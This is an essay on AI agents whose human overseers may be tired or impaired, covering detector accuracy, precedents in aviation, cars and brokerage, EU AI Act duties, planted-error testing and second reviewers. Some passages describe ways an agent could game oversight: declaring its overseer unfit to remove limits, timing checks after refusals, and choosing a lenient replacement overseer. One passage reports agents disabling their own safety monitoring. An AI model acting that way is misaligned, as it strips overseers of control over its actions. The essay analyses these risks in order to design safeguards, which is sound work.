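Suppose an overseer is impaired in 5% of sessions. A detector raises an alarm in 80% of the impaired sessions (its sensitivity) and stays silent in 90% of the others (its specificity). In 1,000 sessions, this gives:

| | Impaired | Not impaired | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alarm | 40 | 95 | 135 |
| No alarm | 10 | 855 | 865 |
| Total | 50 | 950 | 1,000 |

Only 40 of the 135 alarms are correct, or about 30%. The detector wrongly flags just a tenth of the unimpaired sessions, but there are 19 times as many unimpaired sessions as impaired ones.

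The detectors described above would do worse. With the average sensitivity and specificity for speech, 80% and 77%, about 15% of alarms would be right. If Jamalifard and colleagues' system had a sensitivity and specificity of 72.1% each, 12% of its alarms would be right.

A better detector helps less than knowing when impairment is likely. Raising the specificity from 90% to 95% would increase the share of correct alarms to 46%. But if the overseer is impaired in half of all 4 a.m. sessions, 89% of the original detector's alarms at that hour are correct. When impairment is that common, Marek's employer might as well provide a second reviewer for every risky command at 4 a.m. and do without the detector.

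Waiting for a second alarm also seems to help, but probably less than it would if the two alarms were independent. With independent alarms, two in a row would be right 77% of the time, although the detector would then catch only 64% of impaired sessions. But if Joan types slowly because of arthritis, she will set off the alarm on Tuesday for the same reason as on Monday.

### What a false alarm costs

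Whether a 30% chance of being right is good enough depends on what the agent does next.

| Response to the 135 alarms | Effect in the 95 false alarms | Effect in the 40 correct ones |
|---|---|---|
| Ask a simpler question | The overseer sees less detail and may feel patronised | The overseer may be able to answer |
| Add a second reviewer for five minutes | Colleagues spend about eight hours in total | Someone rested checks the command |
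| Take the decision away | A capable person loses the decision | The person avoids a mistake, if the new decider does better |

There are about 2.4 false alarms for each correct one, so on average a response is worthwhile only if it helps an impaired overseer at least 2.4 times as much as it harms an unimpaired one. Asking a simpler question easily meets this standard if the full details are one tap away. It is reasonable to spend eight hours of colleagues' time checking deletions on a hospital system, but not checking whether to remove temporary files.

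Taking away Joan's decision about her internet provider would be unjustified, because she has a right to make it and a bad choice would only lose her some money. English law also requires much stronger evidence than an alarm that is probably false before anyone treats her as unable to decide.

Asking Joan a simpler question also gives her a chance to show that the alarm was false. If the agent decides for her instead, it won't correct its mistaken estimate of her reliability, and that error will distort its later decisions about when to defer to her.

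The detector also misses 10 of the 50 impaired sessions, so even when it raises no alarm, Marek's agent should treat his approval of a dangerous command with caution.

### What the agent gains from the finding

An agent that can declare its overseer unfit can remove the main limit on what it does. It could learn to misuse this ability even without wanting power. If its developer trained it to finish tasks, and it finished more of them when it judged the overseer impaired because nobody could refuse, training would reward it for making that judgment. The developer would also benefit from that judgment if customers prefer an agent that interrupts them less.

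The timing of the checks could introduce the bias. Suppose Marek is alert and refuses a deletion. With a specificity of 90%, one check has a 10% chance of wrongly classifying him as impaired. If the agent could run five independent checks after his refusal, the chance of at least one false alarm would be 41%. An agent biased toward the deletion would have no reason to run any checks after an approval, though an approval he gives while sleepy is the greater danger. Separate software should therefore run the checks at fixed times, before the agent knows his answer.

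Agents can also read too much into what people tell them. ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026) describes incidents that OpenAI reported in October 2026, in which its agents took routine instructions as permission to weaken safety monitoring. Marek might type, "I'm shattered, just get on with it." His agent could treat this both as evidence that he is unfit to approve deletions and as permission to make them itself. Those readings are inconsistent, because if he is too tired to approve one deletion, he is also too tired to approve all of them in advance.

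The simplest protection is to let a finding of impairment reduce what the agent may do but never extend it. If the agent suspects that Marek is impaired, it can pause or page a colleague, but it can't start approving its own commands. Joan's agent can keep following her standing rules, but her impairment doesn't authorize it to choose a new provider for her.

This rule removes most of the agent's incentive to find its overseer unfit. But the agent could still use such a finding to replace a strict overseer with a lenient one, so the agent shouldn't choose the replacement.

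### Planes, cars and brokerage accounts

Some machines and companies already act on signs that a person can't protect themselves or others. Garmin's Autoland system can land a small plane if the pilot becomes incapacitated. *Emergency Autoland Overview*, from the US aviation regulator (FAA), explains what triggers the system, and *Hands off*, from the pilots' association AOPA, describes a test flight. Euro NCAP, which publishes safety ratings for new cars, awards points for stopping a car when its driver no longer responds, under conditions listed in its *Safe Driving Driver Engagement Protocol* (2026). FINRA, which oversees US brokerage firms, lets them delay suspicious payments and trades under its rule *2165. Financial Exploitation of Specified Adults*.

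| | Plane | Car | Brokerage account |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | No response from the pilot after erratic flying or an emergency descent, or someone presses the Autoland button | Eyes closed for six seconds, or no look back at the road within three seconds of a warning | Reasonable belief that someone is exploiting a customer who is at least 65 or has an impairment |
| Action | Lands at a suitable airport | Slows to a safe stop or a crawl | Holds the payment or trade for up to 55 business days |
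| Who is told | Air traffic control, nearby pilots and passengers | The driver, through warnings | The customer and a trusted contact, within two business days |
| How the person regains control | Pressing a button | Responding | Satisfying the firm or waiting for the hold to end; a regulator or court can end it early |

The plane and the car take over because doing nothing would soon cause a crash. An agent is rarely in that position. If Joan doesn't answer a message, she is probably in the garden. Even in an emergency, Autoland looks for a suitable runway instead of completing the planned trip, and the car stops instead of driving its owner home. These precedents support letting an agent bring its work to a safe halt, but not letting it carry on unsupervised.

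The first real use of Autoland also showed that an automated system can wrongly report that a person is incapacitated. In December 2025, a plane climbing out of Aspen, Colorado, lost cabin pressure at 23,000 feet. Its two pilots put on oxygen masks, and the emergency systems engaged automatically. AIN's *King Air B200 Lands Safely after Garmin Emergency Autoland Activation* (2025) reports that Autoland announced "pilot incapacitation" over the radio, although both pilots were fit. The plane's operator explained in Ryan's *Garmin Autoland Activation Was Crew Decision* that the pilots had chosen to leave Autoland on. But Denver7's *In a first, plane makes emergency landing at RMMA using automated technology* reported that the pilot had been incapacitated.

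Acting on the loss of pressure was sensible, since it can make pilots pass out. The error was to announce a conclusion about the pilots when the system had detected only a loss of cabin pressure. A similar mistake by Joan's agent could be harder to correct. If it tells her daughter "Joan is confused", the daughter may repeat this to the bank and the doctor, and neither will know that the agent inferred it from some slow typing.

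Cars respond to drowsiness more gently than to unresponsiveness. Under Euro NCAP's protocol, a car that detects a drowsy driver warns them and makes its collision and lane warnings or interventions more sensitive. The driver keeps control but can't switch off the extra protection, which lasts until the journey ends or, in some cars, until the system detects that the driver is alert again. Marek's agent could reasonably follow this model by continuing to take his instructions while adding a second reviewer he can't dismiss.

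### The brokerage rule

The brokerage rule is the closest to Joan's situation because the customer is awake, answering and perhaps insisting. It also addresses the conflict of interest by letting only named categories of supervisory, compliance or legal staff place a hold, so the broker who handles the account usually can't do it alone. The firm must start an internal review immediately and record who authorised the hold and why. It doesn't have to notify the trusted contact if it suspects that person of exploiting the customer.

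FINRA also encourages firms to try to resolve the matter with the customer before placing a hold, unless doing so first would cause more harm, according to the law firm Moore & Van Allen.

The rule's weakness is how long it lets a firm rely on its own judgment. The first hold lasts up to 15 business days, and the firm can add ten more if its own review supports its suspicion. To extend the hold again, by up to 30 days, the firm must have informed a regulator or court. A customer who is neither confused nor a victim could therefore wait five weeks for their money before the firm has to tell any outside body.

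In August 2026, FINRA (2026) proposed raising the maximum from 55 to 145 business days (29 weeks) when the authorities need longer to investigate. It also proposed a separate delay of up to ten business days for customers of any age if the firm reasonably suspects fraud.

Many customers have nobody for the firm to notify. AltsWire's *FINRA Proposes Changes to Combat Fraud and Protect Senior Investors* cites a 2024 survey in which only 42% of investors had named a trusted contact. In a comment to FINRA on behalf of state regulators, NASAA (2026) also noted that some firms had asked customers for a contact without explaining in writing when the firm might call that person.

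### Safeguards for Joan and Marek

Joan has agreed to one trigger, a large payment to someone new. Any other triggers should also be events that someone else could check, such as three requests for the same explanation in one morning. "Seems confused" is too vague, because the agent would decide what it means. Marek's employer could choose "awake for more than 17 hours" or "approved a planted deletion", within the legal limits on monitoring staff.

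The agent's response to a trigger should be easy to undo. Holding a payment for two days usually meets this test, but cancelling Joan's bank card doesn't. The hold also needs an end date, or Joan could permanently lose control over the payment. It is less obvious what should happen on that date. If the payment goes out automatically, a fraudster only has to wait, and if the agent cancels it, the agent has overruled Joan. It is probably best to require a person to speak to her before the hold ends. If she still wants to pay on a morning when she can explain why, the payment should go through.

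The agent should tell Joan about the hold and also tell someone she has named. The message should report what happened and leave the diagnosis out:

> Joan asked me to send £5,000 to someone she has not paid before. I am holding the payment until noon on Thursday, as she arranged in March. She knows about this. Could you please ring her?

Joan should name a second person in case her daughter is away or is the one asking for the money. Someone with no relatives or friends could name a professional, such as a solicitor. The developer shouldn't take this role, because it would be judging an alarm raised by its own product.

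Joan and Marek also need a way to contest a finding that they are impaired, but the same method won't suit every case. If the agent has only started asking Joan simpler questions, she should be able to end that with one tap on "show me everything", just as a pilot can take back control of the plane with one button. For the £5,000, a tap isn't enough, because a fraudster on the phone could tell her to do it. A person should hear her objection, and the agent should give that person its evidence but take no part in the decision.

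A rested colleague, rather than Marek himself, should decide whether Marek can go on approving deletions. Tired people don't always know how tired they are, and *Towards Generalizable Drowsiness Monitoring with Physiological Sensors* found objective measures more sensitive to drowsiness than people's own ratings. Marek can still challenge a false record of impairment afterwards, which matters if his employer might use it against him.

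### Privacy

To detect impairment from speech or typing, an agent would have to monitor its overseer nearly all the time. This monitoring would also create a kind of medical record, because a list of the mornings when the agent flagged the overseer as confused could interest an insurer or a relative who wants to challenge the overseer's will.

European car law limits this kind of monitoring. Under the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2021/1341* (2021), a drowsiness warning system must be able to work without facial recognition or other biometric information, and may continuously record and keep only the data it needs to operate. It can look for signs of drowsiness in steering and lane position instead. Similarly, an agent could judge Joan only by her answers to its questions, not by her voice or face. However, indirect signs may be less reliable, and the Commission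 refers to the "relative immaturity" of the technology.

Deleting everything would protect Joan's privacy but leave her unable to show that a finding was wrong. A compromise is to keep a record of the event that set off the trigger, what the agent did and who reviewed it, and delete the rest. Joan should be able to read this record and decide in advance what her daughter may see.

### Discrimination

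Detectors may also be less accurate for some groups than others. A speech system might misclassify a stammer or an unfamiliar accent as cognitive decline, and a typing system might do the same with a tremor. If specificity were 80% for one group instead of 90%, its members would face 190 false alarms per 1,000 sessions in the earlier example instead of 95, and only 17% of their alarms would be correct.

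Comparing people with their own past behaviour helps. Ersoy and colleagues gained two to three percentage points by setting thresholds for each driver. But if the agent keeps updating its baseline for Joan, it may miss a slow decline, and if it never updates it, her arthritis will set off more alarms each year.

Another remedy is to test on a wide range of people. Euro NCAP requires driver monitoring to work for all six categories on a standard scale of skin colour and for eyelid openings from 6 to 12 millimetres. If dark sunglasses stop the system from working, it has to alert the driver. An agent should likewise suspend its typing check if Joan's wrist is in plaster. Euro NCAP's age range ends at 80, but dementia is most common in people older than that.

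Using age as a trigger can also be discriminatory. At 74, Joan would fall under FINRA's existing rule even if her mind were sound, while a confused 50-year-old customer would qualify only if the firm noticed an impairment. The proposed fraud delay avoids this difference in its wording because it covers customers of any age. But staff who expect older people to be easy victims may still suspect fraud sooner when Joan makes an unusual payment than when her daughter does.

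## What should change in oversight rules that assume a competent overseer?

Oversight rules should require organisations to appoint a competent overseer and to plan for times when that person is tired or doesn't answer. The EU's AI Act requires overseers to have competence, training and authority, but an overseer who is exhausted at 4 a.m. still has all three. Airlines and hospitals limit working hours, but a limit helps only if someone rested can take over and knows what is going on. For an agent's most dangerous actions, it is safer to require a second, independent approval and to make sure that nothing terrible happens if nobody alert replies.

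### What the AI Act requires

The Act's oversight duties cover "high-risk" AI systems, such as those used in hiring, lending and policing. The European Commission publishes the current text under *Article 14* and *Article 26*.

Article 14 mainly concerns the provider, the company that develops the system. The provider must design it so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the overseers must be able to:

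1. understand what the system can and can't do, and spot when it goes wrong;
2. remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a system's output;
3. interpret the output correctly;
4. decide not to use the system, or override it;
5. stop it, so that it halts in a safe state.

Article 26 requires the deployer, the organisation that uses the system, to assign oversight to people with "the necessary competence, training and authority, as well as the necessary support".

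Neither article mentions fatigue, illness or the length of a shift. Automation bias is the only human weakness they name, and their remedy is for overseers to be aware of it. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025) argue that awareness doesn't adequately address the causes of the bias, which lie in the system's design and the setting where people use it. Marek could take a course on automation bias and still approve the deletion the next night.

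A lawyer could argue that the Act already covers him, because it requires effective oversight whenever a system is in use, including at 4 a.m., and "necessary support" could include a colleague to relieve him. But the wording about use applies to the system's design, and Article 26 leaves deployers free to organise their own resources. Enforcement would also be difficult, because it is much easier for an inspector to check a training certificate than to find out whether an engineer was awake. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) points out that traditional compliance tests can't easily assess whether oversight is effective.

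The two articles require a second person only when a system identifies someone remotely from their face or other biometric data. At least two competent people must then separately confirm the match before the deployer acts on it. This rule has exceptions for policing, migration, border control and asylum.

None of these duties applies yet. Most were due to start in August 2026, but an amendment that took effect on 27 July postponed them, as National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 14*, they will now apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in the Act, such as hiring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that EU safety law already covers. The amendment, the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), gives late technical standards as one reason for the delay. It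 also relaxed a separate duty to train staff in using AI. According to AI Campus' *EU AI Act* (2026), employers must still support training but no longer have to guarantee that each person reaches a certain level.

These articles would probably not help Marek or Joan even after 2027. The Act's list includes safety components of critical digital infrastructure, but under the amendment, systems meant solely for automation, efficiency or user assistance don't count as safety components. An agent that frees disk space is probably one of those systems. The Act doesn't apply in England, where Joan lives. Even if she lived in Dublin, Article 26 wouldn't cover her use of an agent, because the definition of a deployer excludes personal, non-professional use, as the German technology association VDE notes.

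### A named person is a weak safeguard

The European Commission's Joint Research Centre tested whether professionals would correct a discriminatory AI system. *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, by Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, describes an online experiment with 1,411 people who worked in banking or human resources in Italy and Germany. Each chose 12 times between two applicants for a job or a loan. The applicants were real people who had earlier taken a test of arithmetic or trustworthiness, and the professionals earned more for picking someone who had done well.

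A third of the professionals received no AI advice. Another third received advice from a "fair" system that ignored gender and nationality, and the rest received advice from a "generic" system that favoured men and, to a lesser extent, Germans. The researchers told this last group that relying on the system might lead them to discriminate.

The professionals followed the generic system as readily as the fair one. Without AI they had slightly favoured women, but with the generic system they discriminated against women and Italians. The warning evidently didn't prevent this, which is a problem for a law that relies on awareness.

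In the experiment reported in the EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025), participants chose the applicant the system clearly preferred only about 55% of the time, and most would have earned more by always following its advice. Yet their choices still reflected the system's bias. They had only a few euros at stake and nobody had asked them to prevent discrimination, so a real reviewer with clear instructions might do better. The experiment also didn't test tired people. In later interviews, participants said they would put their company's interests above their own view of fairness. The paper concludes that organisations need a whole system of oversight instead of relying on individuals.

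The European Data Protection Supervisor, which monitors how EU institutions use personal data, reaches a similar conclusion. Its *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) rejects the assumption that operators are always able to do the task, because they may not be in the right mental state to take over. It also rejects the assumption that they can always overrule the system in practice. From 2014 to 2019, an algorithm in Poland sorted unemployed people into groups that received different amounts of help. Job advisers could change the result, but they had too many cases and too little training, and some managers discouraged or banned changes.

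### Paying people to watch a reliable system

As an AI system improves, keeping people checking it properly becomes more expensive. Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon of the Wharton School call this the human-AI contracting paradox. Wharton's *When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder* explains that reviewers of a reliable system spend their effort on outputs that are almost always right, so a company must pay them more to make the effort worthwhile. The company might rationally accept occasional failures, or even choose a less reliable system because it keeps people engaged.

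Yin, Su and Li (2026) proved in *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox* that if pay depends only on whether the final results are right, the pay needed to sustain any given level of effort grows without limit as the AI's errors become rarer. Their solution is to plant some deliberate AI errors among the tasks and pay a bonus for catching them.

Suppose a reviewer's chance of catching a bad command equals their effort, *e*, on a scale from 0 to 1, and that effort costs them the equivalent of £½*e*² per command. The employer wants the reviewer to catch half of the bad commands. If the AI makes errors at rate *p* and the employer pays a bonus *R* for each correct result, the reviewer does best with *e* = *pR*. If the employer instead plants errors in a share ρ of commands and pays *b* for each one caught, the reviewer does best with *e* = ρ*b*.

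| AI's error rate | Bonus needed per correct result | Average pay per command | Average pay with planted errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | £5 | £4.75 | £0.25 |
| 1% | £50 | £49.75 | £0.25 |
| 0.1% | £500 | £499.75 | £0.25 |

The last column assumes that 5% of commands contain a planted error and that the reviewer earns £10 for catching one. Paying for correct results wastes so much money because, at a 1% error rate, a reviewer who looked at none of the commands would still collect £50 for 99 in 100 of them.

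A bonus for catching the AI's real errors would also average 25p in this example. But at an error rate of 0.1%, each bonus would have to be £500, and the reviewer would see a real error only once in a thousand commands. The employer would also have to find out which commands were bad.

The model treats attention as a choice, which is its main limitation here. A bonus might stop Marek from reading the news while he approves commands, but it won't make him less tired if he has missed a night's sleep.

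### Planted errors as a test

Planted errors may also help overseers catch bad commands by making them less rare. In 2005, Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues asked volunteers to look for tools in cluttered pictures resembling baggage scans. The volunteers missed 7% of the tools when half the pictures contained one, but 30% when only one in a hundred did. Airports make threats less rare by inserting fake weapons into scans at unpredictable moments, and screeners learn immediately whether they caught each one.

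A few planted commands can't measure one person's alertness precisely. If Marek caught five out of ten, his true catch rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 20% to 80%. At two a night, he would need a week of shifts to see ten. His employer could get a useful figure sooner by pooling results from the whole team and comparing 9 p.m. with 4 a.m.

The tests take reviewers' time, and a badly designed one could do damage. The planted deletion must be unable to run, and the tester must tell Marek afterwards so that he doesn't spend an hour investigating it. If he learns to recognise the fake commands, his score will be a poor measure of how well he reviews real ones.

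### Pilots and junior doctors

US rules for passenger airlines, in force since 2014, account for changes in a pilot's fitness during the day. For a standard crew making one or two flights, the maximum duty period is 14 hours if it starts between 7 a.m. and noon, 12 hours if it starts at 9 p.m., and 9 hours if it starts between midnight and 4 a.m. Pilots must first have ten hours off, with the chance to sleep for eight. They must also declare themselves fit before each flight, and the airline can't let them continue if they report being too tired.

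Marek works from 9 p.m. to 7 a.m., so he would be within the limit. He could also have slept eight hours before getting up at 8 a.m. By 4 a.m. he would have been awake for twenty hours, and only his own declaration would keep him from working. He might not realise how tired he is, or might not want to let his colleagues down.

There is some evidence that long duty periods are dangerous. In 2003, Jeffrey Goode found that 20% of US airline accidents involving human error happened to pilots who had been on duty for at least ten hours, although those hours made up only 10% of pilots' duty time. The sample was small, and long duty periods may differ from short ones in other ways.

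Hospital trials have given less support to strict limits on doctors' shifts. In the FIRST trial, published in 2016, Karl Bilimoria and colleagues randomly assigned 117 US surgical training programmes to standard or flexible rules. The standard rules limited first-year doctors to 16-hour shifts and more senior trainees to 28-hour shifts. The flexible rules removed these limits and the minimum time off between shifts, but both groups still had to average no more than 80 hours a week. Patients died or had serious complications after 9.1% of operations under flexible rules and 9.0% under standard ones.

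The iCOMPARE trial did the same with 63 programmes in internal medicine. Jeffrey Silber and colleagues reported in 2019 that the share of patients who died within 30 days went from 12.6% to 12.5% in the flexible group and from 12.7% to 12.2% in the standard group. The researchers had decided beforehand to count flexible rules as no worse if they could rule out a disadvantage of one percentage point. The upper limit of their estimate was 0.93 points, so the flexible rules narrowly met that standard.

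One likely reason longer shifts did no visible harm is that shorter shifts mean more handovers, to doctors who are more rested but know less about the patient. In FIRST, 13.2% of trainees under standard rules reported having to leave during an operation, compared with 7.0% under flexible rules, and 46.3% reported handing over patients with active problems, compared with 32.0%.

Staffing matters as well. A 2020 trial in six US children's intensive care units found more serious errors when trainees worked shorter shifts. But each trainee had more patients on the shorter shifts (8.8 on average instead of 6.7), and the difference in errors disappeared once the researchers adjusted for workload.

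These trials don't show that tired people work safely. First-year doctors in iCOMPARE slept almost as much under flexible rules (6.9 hours a day) as under standard ones (7.0 hours). Trainees also work alongside senior doctors and nurses who can catch their mistakes, whereas Marek is on his own.

Marek's employer could make things worse by relieving him at 4 a.m. if the next engineer doesn't know that last night's backup exists in only one place. A good handover reduces this risk. In a study published in 2014, medical errors fell by 23% after nine children's hospitals in the US and Canada introduced a structured handover, though the study compared the hospitals only with their own earlier records. Marek's agent could keep a running list of unfinished problems and why each one is dangerous.

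Shorter turns at the screen are another option. In Mackworth's wartime research, people who alternated half an hour of watching with half an hour of rest maintained their initial performance. This schedule requires two people for every post, unless the reviewer can do other useful work in between.

### A second reviewer

A second check can reduce the share of hazards missed. In an example from *Beyond single-channel agentic benchmarking* (2026), a human catches 80% of hazards and an AI system catches 60%. If their misses are independent, together they miss only 0.2 × 0.4 = 8%.

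This assumes that the two miss different things. In practice, if one reviewer misses a dangerous command, another is more likely to miss it too. For example, Anthropic's testers refused only six of the 116 dangerous commands that its classifier missed. If the errors had been independent, they would have refused about 16.

Two people can also rely on each other. In 2000, Linda Skitka and colleagues reported that two-person crews in a flight simulation were no better than individuals at avoiding errors caused by trusting automation. In a 2021 study, Johanna Westbrook and colleagues watched nurses give more than 5,000 doses of medicine at an Australian children's hospital. The nurses did nearly all the required double-checks, but hardly ever independently, and the checks were not associated with fewer errors.

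The EDPS describes a better arrangement for urgent work, in which both people judge the case at the same time without seeing each other's answers. Marek's agent should therefore ask the second engineer "Should I delete this directory?" rather than "Marek has approved this deletion. Do you agree?"

A second engineer on duty every night would add 3,650 hours of work a year. Calling one for three irreversible commands a week, at 20 minutes each, would take 52 hours a year plus standby pay. But a colleague who has just woken up can be groggy for half an hour, so it would be better to call someone where it is daytime.

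### Fewer approvals and safer stops

A less demanding approach is to let software check routine actions and ask people only about plans and irreversible steps. The software will sometimes be wrong, so people should also review a sample of what it allowed. If they review 10% of actions, they have only a 10% chance of seeing any particular mistake, but an 88% chance of seeing a mistake that occurs 20 times at least once. The EDPS warns that the harm may already have happened by the time people review an action, so sampling is better suited to actions on log files than to actions on backups.

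Wharton's summary of Bastani and Cachon's work supports this division. People can oversee a system with less effort if it is predictably good at some tasks and predictably bad at others, because they know where to look. However, it is hard to decide in advance which actions are irreversible. A deleted directory can be recovered only if another copy exists, and that can change from one day to the next. The agent would have to check each time, and if it made a mistake, it would apply the wrong procedure to the command.

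It also helps if less depends on a quick reply. Article 14 requires a stop button that leaves the system in a safe state, but someone still has to press it. Marek's employer could instead require a second person to approve every deletion, with refusal as the default.

To stop the disk filling up in the meantime, the employer can keep a large dummy file on it that the agent may delete in an emergency. If the disk fills at 10 gigabytes an hour, deleting a 50-gigabyte file would move the deadline from 5 a.m. to 10 a.m., three hours after the day shift arrives. Keeping 50 gigabytes of storage unused costs far less than hiring a second engineer. Not every emergency has such a simple solution, but employers should look for one before relying on somebody's judgment in the middle of the night.

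### What the rules could require

The EDPS's *Checklist on human intervention on automated decision-making (ADM)* (2026) already contains many of these measures. It suggests a maximum workload per shift, "cool-down" periods after high-stakes decisions, rotation between tasks, planted errors, and independent review by more than one person when a decision has serious effects. It also recommends that operators be able to halt the whole system without fear of reprisal. But the checklist is a voluntary tool for EU institutions. It gives no numbers for workload or rest and has no item on whether the operator has slept.

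For high-risk systems, regulators could turn this into three requirements:

- **Measure oversight at its weakest.** Deployers should test how many planted errors their reviewers catch late in a shift and at night, and keep the results.
- **Don't let one tired person authorise irreversible harm.** An action that could seriously hurt others should need a second, independent approval if the first person is working at night or has been awake for more than a set number of hours.
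- **Plan for no answer.** Deployers should show what the system will do if nobody fit to decide replies in time.

The first would also make Article 14's requirement for effective oversight easier to enforce, because an inspector could look at the results. The World Economic Forum's *The oversight paradox* similarly proposes that rules require a demonstrated ability to override the system instead of just a reviewer's presence.

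A legal limit on the number of approvals per shift would be harder to justify. Nobody has measured how quickly people get worse at approving agents' actions, so the limit would be a guess, and an employer could meet it by bundling forty commands into one prompt. Hours awake are a better basis for a rule, though employers would have to ask staff about their sleep, which is intrusive, and staff could easily lie.

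The most serious objection is cost. European lawmakers have just relaxed the training duty, partly because of the burden on small firms, so they are unlikely to welcome new duties. But most of the extra work would come from the few actions that can't be undone. The EU also may not need to amend the Act again, because the technical standards are late and their drafters could still include fitness and staffing before the oversight duties begin in December 2027.

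Without such changes, the named overseer may be there mainly to take the blame. Passi and Singh (2026) warn in *The Oversight Fallacy* that people who oversee agents can become "moral crumple zones", absorbing responsibility for failures that others caused. If Marek approves the deletion, the log will show his name and the time, but not the rota that left him alone. The EDPS checklist recommends investigating why the whole system failed instead of looking for a scapegoat.

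### People with no second reviewer

Passi and Singh want the companies that build agents and the organisations that deploy them to share responsibility for oversight. Joan has no organisation deploying the agent for her, so the agent's developer, other businesses, or people she chooses must provide whatever an employer would have provided.

Some of the workplace remedies would be wrong for a woman with dementia. Planting an error to test her would mean sending her a fake bill, which she might worry about all day. It would also treat her choices as if they had right answers.

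Other protections don't need a colleague. British banks can hold a payment for up to 72 extra hours if they have reasonable grounds to suspect fraud, which gives Joan an outside check even if her daughter is away. British consumers can also usually cancel a contract made online within 14 days. If Joan agreed to switch internet provider on a morning when she seemed muddled, her agent could ask her again on a clearer morning, while she can still cancel. She might have to pay for the days of service she had used, and the agent should first check that her pendant will keep working during the switch.

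If developers hold every home user's large first payments for a day by default, some people will find it annoying to wait before paying a new builder. They should be able to turn the delay off, but the change should only take effect the next day. Otherwise, a fraudster could talk them through turning it off and paying in a single phone call.

A freelancer who looks after a clinic's website is responsible for other people's data, as Marek is, but has nobody to page. Her best second reviewer may be herself after a night's sleep. In the afternoon, she could set her agent to move files into a holding folder instead of deleting them, and to empty the folder only after she has looked through it the next morning. This takes up some storage and delays deletion by a night, so she also needs to set aside spare space in advance in case a disk is about to fill up.
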